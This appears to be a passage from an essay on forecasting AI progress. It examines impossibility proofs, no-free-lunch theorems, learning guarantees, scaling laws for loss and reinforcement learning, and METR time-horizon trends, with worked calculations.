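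Satisfiability, or SAT, is a standard example of a problem that seems intractable. The task is to determine whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables. SAT is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. In Norton's terms, a forecast that AI will never solve every SAT problem quickly rests on a provisional hypothesis. The hypothesis is fairly well supported, because a fast method for any of thousands of equivalent problems from many fields would also solve SAT quickly, and nobody has found one.

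Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns only the hardest cases. Engineers routinely use SAT programs to check chip designs, with formulas that have huge numbers of variables. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, a 2026 paper about AI systems that search for mathematical proofs, similarly argues that these systems can improve greatly by retrieving useful results or splitting a proof into parts, even though the worst case stays as hard as before.

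Intractability also describes how fast the number of steps grows with input size, so it doesn't determine how many steps a method needs at any particular size. A method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps counts as intractable, but it needs only about a thousand steps for an input of size 10,000.

### A claimed proof that learning human-level AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that no practical method can produce human-level AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, and can sample error-free pairs of a situation s and something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program A, within some limit on its size, that acts like a person slightly more often than chance would:

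Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s, and ε is a small margin. If a person might show two of ten possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and A has to do only a little better. The method may fail often, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof connects this task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which, and earlier work by Shuichi Hirahara implies that it is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

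1. Suppose that a fast method solves Ingenia's task.
2. Give it the samples from any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat the whole procedure often enough to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If any of the resulting programs beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, no short program beats chance.
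5. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it is false and misleading to call human-level AI inevitable in the foreseeable future. They expect any system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the error in the step numbered 2 here. Ingenia's samples come from human behaviour, whereas the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can imitate quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on some of these artificial sources, in which case it couldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

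To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, instead of to human behaviour. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have learned to do it. It would even imply that no practical method can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness exceeds a certain level.

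If the samples can come from anywhere, the theorem is true but restates a familiar fact, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples. Cryptographers design functions to have this property. Human behaviour has far more structure. The distribution of people's chess moves, for example, has to reflect the rules of chess. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) likewise treats quick sampling as a minimum that real data meet, not as a full description of them. Guerzhoy compares overlooking such structure to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is hard in general. A fast method solves any formula whose clauses each contain at most two variables.

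A repaired proof would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is hard. People can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including algorithms whose results look random, and one might argue from this that their behaviour is hard to learn. But learning becomes easier if the data include the written working, and failure is unsurprising if the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key. The proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, since a learner whose bias suits human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy considers inductive bias an obstacle to repairing the proof, not the error in it.

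Children illustrate why bias matters. They learn to speak within a few years, largely from what other people say and do, so at least one kind of learner can acquire a good deal of human behaviour quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children start with human brains, and that nobody knows how to give a machine an equally suitable start. That may be true, but it would be a fact about brains and engineering that their theorem doesn't establish.

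Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands. It doesn't show that learning human behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something possible in principle can be infeasible in practice. But their argument depends on human behaviour being among the distributions that are hard to learn, which they haven't shown.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue from a claim about people instead of a worst case. They hold that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can produce will capture, and that human-level AI is therefore mathematically impossible. This is at least the right kind of premise, since it is about the subject in hand. But a machine could match people's abilities without reproducing any person's behaviour, so the argument also needs a fact that connects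 modelling people to matching them. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss rising benchmark scores, partly because models may have seen the questions in training. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it isn't evidence that machines can't have the abilities.

### Learning without assumptions

Another group of theorems, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, seems to threaten learning of every kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal, and a variation on their example is small enough to work in full. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose that these features completely determine whether a bowl is tasty, and that someone has tried five kinds and found them all tasty. The other three could be tasty (T) or not (N) in 2³ = 8 ways. One predictor expects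 the pattern to continue, and the other expects it to reverse:

| Truth about the three untried kinds | Correct if predicting TTT | Correct if predicting NNN |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 0 |
| TTN | 2 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 1 | 2 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If all eight completions count equally, every predictor, including these two, averages 50%, regardless of the results from the five bowls already tried. Whatever three predictions a predictor makes, all three are correct in one completion, exactly two are correct in three completions, exactly one is correct in three, and none is correct in one.

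According to the general theorem, every learning method has an expected accuracy of 50% on unseen inputs if every possible assignment of two labels to the inputs has equal weight. David Wolpert, who published the theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Researchers often choose between methods by holding back some of the data and seeing which method predicts it best. On Wolpert's interpretation, they would have just as much reason to choose the method that predicts it worst.

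Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights are not a neutral starting point. Under equal weights, each untried bowl is a fair coin toss whatever the others were like, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The valid lesson, they argue, is that no method can learn from data alone. Many standard methods use both data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules supplied by the user.

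Suppose that the model contains M rules, and that the method picks the rule with the fewest errors on m examples. A standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2m )

For 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and a δ of 5%, this is about 2.3 percentage points, so the chosen rule is at most 4.6 points worse than the best rule in the model. If the best rule is wrong 40% of the time, the chosen rule is wrong 40% to 45% of the time. The guarantee only compares the chosen rule with the best one in the model, and the user has to justify the choice of model.

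This is very close to Norton's position. The mathematics is deductive, and the claim that the model contains a good rule is a warranting fact, which has to come from knowledge of the domain. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question the assumption that induction needs a general postulate that the world is suited to it. They find this assumption both in Hume and in discussions of the no-free-lunch theorems.

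A defender of formal theories could say that "choose the rule with the fewest errors" is still a universal rule with a space left for local facts. But the guarantee also requires the examples and future cases to be independent draws from the same source. That is a further factual assumption about the domain, and it is often false. Spammers, for instance, change their messages to get past filters trained on the old ones.

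### Simplicity as a means to a guarantee

A larger class of rules is more likely to contain a good one, but its learning guarantee is weaker. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2026) uses this trade-off to justify a preference for simplicity. It measures complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three suitably placed points on a page in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension can differ from the number of adjustable parameters, as in one family of sine curves that has a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

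Regularisation means accepting a somewhat worse fit in return for a simpler rule. In the version that Sterkenburg defends, the user lists classes of rules in advance and gives each a weight w. The method then picks the rule that minimises

error on the examples + c √( (d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m )

where d is the VC dimension of the rule's class and c is a constant. The penalty is there because simpler classes come with stronger guarantees, so the method doesn't assume that the truth is simple. But the theory can't tell the user how to divide the rules into classes. Someone could put a class of very wavy curves ahead of the straight lines and get a corresponding guarantee. Knowledge of the domain has to justify the division.

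Sterkenburg cites Norton's 2021 book for the consensus that such statistical methods can't explain, for example, why astronomers preferred Copernicus to Ptolemy. Norton could also accept the argument about regularisation, since it still relies heavily on the user's knowledge. But one of its premises is that researchers should aim for such guarantees. That premise states an aim rather than a fact, which supports Steel's complaint that facts don't settle everything about induction.

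We can infer little about large language models from these guarantees. If the VC dimension exceeds the number of examples, the penalty can be more than 100%, in which case the bound permits any error rate. Neural networks often predict well even when they have more parameters than training examples. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2024) concedes that the standard theory seems unable to explain this.

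### The case for a universal rule

Ray Solomonoff proposed a method in the 1960s that needs no choice of model. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and gives each one a weight of

2^(−L)

where L is the program's length in bits. Its prediction is the weighted vote of all these programs. A 20-bit program counts about a million times as much as a 40-bit one. If the data are 010101 and so on for a hundred digits, "repeat 01 for ever" is normally shorter than "repeat 01 fifty times, then print zeros", because the second program has to contain the number fifty. The method therefore seems to have an answer to Goodman's trick with the date.

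No computer can carry out the method exactly, because of the halting problem. Even so, if some program of L bits predicts the data well, the method's total loss is guaranteed to exceed that program's by at most about L bits. For a million-bit program, that excess is negligible over a trillion tokens, but the guarantee is useless over the first thousand.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that a version of this method is the only known answer to a deeper no-free-lunch problem. Using past problems to choose a model for the next one is itself a prediction from past cases, so the same counting argument applies.

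Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. A creature survives the day if its function returns that day's number unchanged. Suppose the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the survivors will pass a test on a new number, the same fraction as before selection. They infer that learners must start with a bias that does not come from experience, and that real evolution had one because simple molecular machinery computes simple functions more often.

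This is a mathematical form of the regress from the earlier objections to Norton. He could reply that the counting shows only that past problems don't entail anything about the next one. Concluding that they provide no support requires giving every continuation equal weight, and on his view that weighting needs a factual reason.

The universal method also has its own weakness, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction* that for any finite data, a suitable language can reverse the ranking of any hypotheses that fit them. For example, the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue is short in a language with "grue" as a built-in command.

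Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolute measure of simplicity exists, and they measure length relative to all the information a predictor already has. Like Schurz, they care only about competing with methods that someone could actually use. They prove that a rival can do better only to the extent that its program already contains information about the data.

The theorem is impressive, but the predictions still depend heavily on the information the predictor starts with. For example, an ellipse is a short description of a planet's orbit for someone who already knows Newton's laws. Norton could say that those laws justify the inference and that the program length merely reflects them. Ebtekar and colleagues could answer that their rule is still the same for every subject, which Norton says is impossible. Forecasters can't run the rule in any case, so they still have to find out which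 facts favour one continuation of a trend over another.

### From tested tasks to new ones

A forecaster who expects an AI system that has succeeded at a thousand tasks to succeed at others must first say which others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that a system's lowest possible average over all mixtures of a set of tasks is its score on its worst task, because a mixture can consist of that task alone. A system that scores 99% on each of 99 tasks and 5% on one more averages 98% if all the tasks are equally common, but 52% if the hard task makes up half the work.

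Random sampling can justify predictions about untested tasks. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tasks at random from a full list of what a firm's staff did last year, and the system completes 950. The sample then supports a prediction that the system would complete about 95% of the whole list, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The prediction doesn't extend to next year's work if the work changes. Benchmarks rarely provide even this much support, because their designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to score instead of drawing them at random from the work people want done.

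Knowing how a system does a task can support predictions about cases it hasn't been tested on. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a system trains on the sums of 100,000 of these pairs and adds the other 900,000 correctly, it can't simply have memorised the answers. If researchers then find that it adds digit by digit and carries, they have a reason to expect correct answers for longer numbers too, as long as the procedure doesn't stop at three digits.

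Ebtekar and colleagues suggest, on what they call preliminary evidence, that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. If they do, this would be a much broader fact of the same kind, because such a system would tend to find the rule behind a task instead of memorizing its cases. This tendency would help less where success depends on information the system has never had, such as what a client agreed to in an unrecorded conversation.

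## Scaling laws and the loss of larger models

Scaling laws are equations that relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of data or the training compute. Researchers fit them to many training runs and use them to predict the loss of larger models.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss of language models falls as a power of model size, dataset size and training compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in a given quantity cuts the loss by the same percentage. They measured an exponent of about 0.076 for model size, so ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%. They also advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

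Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better. This was a real prediction, because Gopher's compute was almost 200 times the largest budget in one of the three methods they used to reach that conclusion.

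The two groups disagreed partly because of small differences in method. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* attributes the disagreement to a fixed training schedule that made shorter runs look worse than they were. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes later explanations, including that Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. It also finds that the Chinchilla advice still holds under various changes to the analysis. Kaplan's curves fitted Kaplan's runs well but were not a good guide to larger ones.

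### Two fits to the same experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed this equation for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because no predictor could foresee every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

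Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants by recovering 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and got a significantly different fit. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. The same mistake produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

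| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The one-gigawatt site worked out earlier could train a model with 4.4 trillion parameters on 88 trillion tokens in 100 days. The original constants give a loss of

1.693 + 0.021 + 0.044 = 1.758

and the replication gives

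1.817 + 0.019 + 0.017 = 1.853

At 20 tokens per parameter, the two predictions separate as follows:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Original constants | Replication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.531 | 2.530 | 0.001 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.025 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.897 | 1.955 | 0.058 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.795 | 1.878 | 0.083 |
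| 4.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.758 | 1.853 | 0.095 |

The experiments went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so the last three rows are extrapolations. A gap of 0.095 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct token is 17.2% on the original curve and 15.7% on the replication's. But the curves differ greatly in how much compute a given loss requires. The original curve reaches 1.897 at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the replication's needs about 21 times as much. A loss of 1.80 takes a little under 10²⁶ FLOP on the original curve and is impossible on the replication's, because it is below that curve's E.

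The replication is probably closer to the truth. It fits the recovered data better, and it implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods, while the original constants imply about 70. But both fits assume that the equation has the right form, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that projections from their smallest runs differ from projections from their largest. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, object that the equation lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than the alternatives. They predict the loss more accurately with a small neural network. That is useful for filling gaps between experiments, but it gives no reason to trust predictions far outside their range.

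### A licence to go beyond the data

In Norton's terms, extending the curve requires a warranting fact, roughly that whatever made the loss fall as a power law in the tested range keeps working the same way up to the predicted size. A record of successful extrapolation is some evidence for this. According to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI reported that it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. However, this is a company's report about one model, and it doesn't show where the next extrapolation would fail.

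The licence also depends on how developers train their models. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar behaviour in web text and computer code, but only for runs that go through the data no more than once. A developer who runs out of new text and repeats old text can't simply put the larger token count into the equation.

An explanation of why loss follows a power law would be more useful than a longer record, because it would identify the conditions under which the law breaks down. Of the two best-known explanations, one is based on the geometry of the data and the other on the frequency of skills.

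### The geometry of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a network as approximating a smooth function of d independent variables by joining many small linear pieces.

1. Dividing the space of inputs into cubes with sides of length s takes about 1/sᵈ cubes.
2. A network with N parameters can fit about N pieces, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
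3. The error inside each cube is proportional to s², and the loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴.
4. The loss above its minimum is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d).

The dimension d is the number of ways the data vary that matter to the task. Photographs of a clock may have a million pixels, but if only the time changes, d is 1. A high dimension makes progress slow, since halving s takes 2ᵈ times as many parameters. It also makes the power law last longer, because the network has to grow through an enormous range of sizes before it exhausts the detail.

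To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks that used between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' internal activity. The exponents were close to 4/d, as were those for a simple image classifier. For a small version of GPT-2, however, they measured a dimension of at least 90, while an exponent of 0.076 corresponds to 53. This result is consistent with the theory, but only because the theory gives a minimum for the exponent rather than predicting its value.

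The mismatch may be larger, because the figure of 0.076 comes from a fit without the constant E, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving E out can reduce the exponent by more than half. With the replication's exponent of 0.348, the corresponding dimension would be between 11 and 12, further from 90.

Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the geometric account to the amount of data. They find that the exponent depends on the dataset when either model size or the amount of data is effectively unlimited and the other is growing. If one is fixed and the other becomes very large, the remaining improvement shrinks with an exponent of 1 for any dataset. That result would be a convenient warranting fact, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers it of limited relevance, since developers keep increasing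 both model size and data.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) uses the formula in reverse, inferring a dimension of at least about 7.4 from a measured exponent of 0.54 for chemical data. This calculation assumes the theory, so it can't count as a test of it.

If the geometric theory is right, the power law should end when the model has fitted everything except noise, or when it starts to overfit a limited dataset. Sharma and Kaplan also describe the possibility that the data is shaped like a pancake, so thin in some directions that only a very large model can resolve them. At that size, the effective dimension rises and each further improvement requires a larger increase in model size. This change might not be predictable from any measurement on smaller models.

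### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, each of which it either has or lacks. The k-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and training produces the most common skills first. Once a model has the first n skills, its remaining loss comes from tokens that need the others, and the combined share of those tokens is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If α is 1, skills beyond the tenth affect about 6% of tokens, and those beyond the hundredth about 0.6%.

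If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the loss above its minimum falls as N^(−α). For data, the predicted exponent is α/(α + 1) if each skill requires a fixed number of examples, because rarer skills then need more text.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 binary digits contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, the common ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law.

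The evidence from language is much weaker. The researchers grouped 10,000 tokens that a small language model had predicted well, according to which changes to its parameters would improve each prediction. If each group represents a skill, the exponent of 0.083 that they measured implies that the group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08. The slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The replication's exponent of 0.348 would imply a slope of −1.35, which is also within that margin, so the test can't distinguish between very different scaling laws. Under the theory, an exponent of 0.348 also implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the replication found 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. At least the simplest version of the theory therefore seems to be wrong for those models, unless the equation used to estimate both exponents is wrong.

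Barkeshli and colleagues linked about 8,000 points at random and trained small language-model networks to predict the next point on random walks between them. The loss followed a power law even though nothing in the walks does, so a power law in the loss is not good evidence of a power law in skills. It doesn't rule one out either, since different mechanisms could produce similar curves. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives scaling laws for a toy model of word pairs in which word frequencies do follow a power law, and the resulting curves closely match results on two collections of real text.

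Under the frequency theory, forecasters can use how often a skill helps predict a token to estimate how much data a model needs to learn it. If learning a skill takes 1,000 examples and the skill helps with one token in ten billion, a model needs about ten trillion tokens. Developers who write or generate more examples of that skill change its frequency, so the old curve no longer applies. The theory would fail if skills build on one another, because the order in which a model learns them would then depend on more than frequency.

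### Predicting the exponent from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest recent theory. It uses two measured properties of the text to predict how fast loss falls with more data, with no adjustable constants.

The first is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. Suppose it falls as n^(−c). In a sample of D tokens, random noise is about 1/√D, so a model can detect the connection only out to a distance proportional to D^(1/2c). The second property is how much a longer context helps. Suppose the remaining uncertainty about the next token, above its minimum, falls as n^(−u). Putting the two together, the loss above its minimum should fall as

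D^(−u/2c)

For a collection of simple children's stories, u was 0.325 and c was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch matched both predictions within the margin of error over most of the range tested. Ten times as much data would therefore remove about 35% of the reducible loss on the stories and 28% on Wikipedia.

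Here a measured fact about language connects the evidence to the prediction, as Norton's theory requires. The measurement of u isn't fully independent of training, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models, but different kinds of model gave similar values. Their theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, and a better architecture might improve on the predicted exponent.

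The more serious limitation is that the useful context in these experiments was only a few dozen tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of over 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the mechanism still dominates at that scale. Their theory also applies only when data is the limit, so it can't determine which constants to use for the one-gigawatt run.

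### Reinforcement learning and answering time

The equation for loss describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The usual measure at this stage is the pass rate, the share of problems the model solves, and it can't exceed 100%.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fit an S-shaped curve:

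R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᵇ)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model is halfway to the ceiling, and b controls how steep the curve is. With their training recipe, curves fitted to the early part of a run closely matched its final results. They also found that some methods that look better with little compute are worse with a lot of it.

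Other researchers use a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and early results may not distinguish it from an S-curve. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, b is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 hours of chip time. The S-curve gives 24% after 100 hours, 40% after 1,000 and 56% after 10,000. A straight line passes exactly through all three points. After 100,000 hours, the line gives 73% and the S-curve 60%.

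*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both laws fit very well, and that predictions are highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics but vary more in coding and planning. Extrapolations of pretraining loss go much further than a factor of two. The ceiling usually appears only late, at more compute than most researchers can afford. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning outside language modelling, finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute. These laws help developers plan a run but don't predict where the ceiling is.

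A model can also use more computation while answering, for example by writing out longer reasoning or making several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% with ten attempts and 99.4% with a hundred. Benefiting from repeated attempts requires a reliable way to recognise the correct answer, such as a proof checker, and attempts that don't all repeat the same mistake. The scaling law for pretraining includes neither condition, so it doesn't determine how much a model gains from extra computation while answering.

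### From loss to tasks

A model with a lower loss usually performs better, but not on every task. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection. Its average score was also over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Hoffmann's subject scores show that it did better in 51 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

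In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues documented "emergent" abilities, meaning tasks on which smaller models do little better than chance and larger ones do well. If such jumps are common, the scores of small models are a poor guide to how larger ones will do. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct, and mistakes are independent. As the accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

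Schaeffer and colleagues are right that some sudden jumps in performance hide gradual progress. This helps forecasters who can measure the gradual part, but users still need the whole answer to be correct. A small error in forecasting accuracy per token also becomes a larger error in forecasting the share of correct answers. If an answer has ten tokens and errors are independent, 88% accuracy per token gives 28% correct answers, and 92% gives 43%.

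*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews studies in which better metrics don't remove every jump. The frequency theory may explain how loss can fall smoothly while some abilities appear suddenly. A task that depends on one skill would improve abruptly when the model acquires it, while a task that draws on many skills would improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues found both patterns in how well models predicted individual tokens, though gradual improvement was more typical. They caution that some of the sharp drops in loss could be noise, since they had only one model of each size.

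Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and performance in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped, got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to predict, or showed no trend.

The relationship also depended on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, results rose and fell in one study but followed a clean law in another, which gave the models more answers to choose from. The text used to measure loss mattered too. When researchers measured loss on web text, two collections of web training text looked equally good for one task, but when they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better.

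The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and models, so it is not the chance that a randomly chosen ability will scale predictably. Lourie and colleagues note that better methods may improve it. Some apparent failures have simple causes. For example, one task showed no trend in a study whose models covered only a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range. Still, the result is strong evidence against assuming a smooth relationship for a task without checking it.

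*Small-Scale Experiments* reports a more encouraging finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the model's size and design change. This is a good candidate for a warranting fact, but it doesn't support predictions from one generation of models to the next if developers change the data. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model at a task without lowering its pretraining loss.

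### What a larger run would support

If a developer plans a run with ten times the compute of the last one, the same method and enough new text of the same kind, the prediction that its loss will be close to the fitted curve is well licensed. Similar extrapolations have succeeded over larger increases in compute, and the mechanism is at least partly explained. For a run a thousand times larger, it is still reasonable to expect a lower loss, but the exact figure depends heavily on E and on a power law that nobody has tested that far.

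The prediction that the larger model will do better on average across many familiar tasks is also fairly well supported, though less precise. The loss curve does not warrant predicting that the model will acquire a particular ability. That requires evidence that performance on the task improves as loss falls, from models trained on similar data and large enough to do better than chance.

Nobody knows what loss, if any, corresponds to being able to do a scientist's job, so even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict when AI could do that job. A flattening loss curve also doesn't show that useful abilities are about to stop improving, because the last small reductions in loss may come from rare and difficult skills.

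## Trends in the tasks AI systems can complete

Researchers can give models tasks and record which ones they complete, which measures what the models can do more directly than loss does. The best-known measurements come from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR summarises each model by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

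### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR recruits software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it can't get enough valid successes, which happened for 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 suite, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model then makes around eight attempts at each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

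p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The constant b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/b), which is a quarter of h if b is 1.

METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January 2026 on a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software:

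| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May it had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the data hardly show at what task length its success rate would drop to one half.

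### Choosing a period to extend

METR's January figures imply that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon would need 3.4 doublings to go from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and 7.0 doublings to go from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
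|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 30 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |

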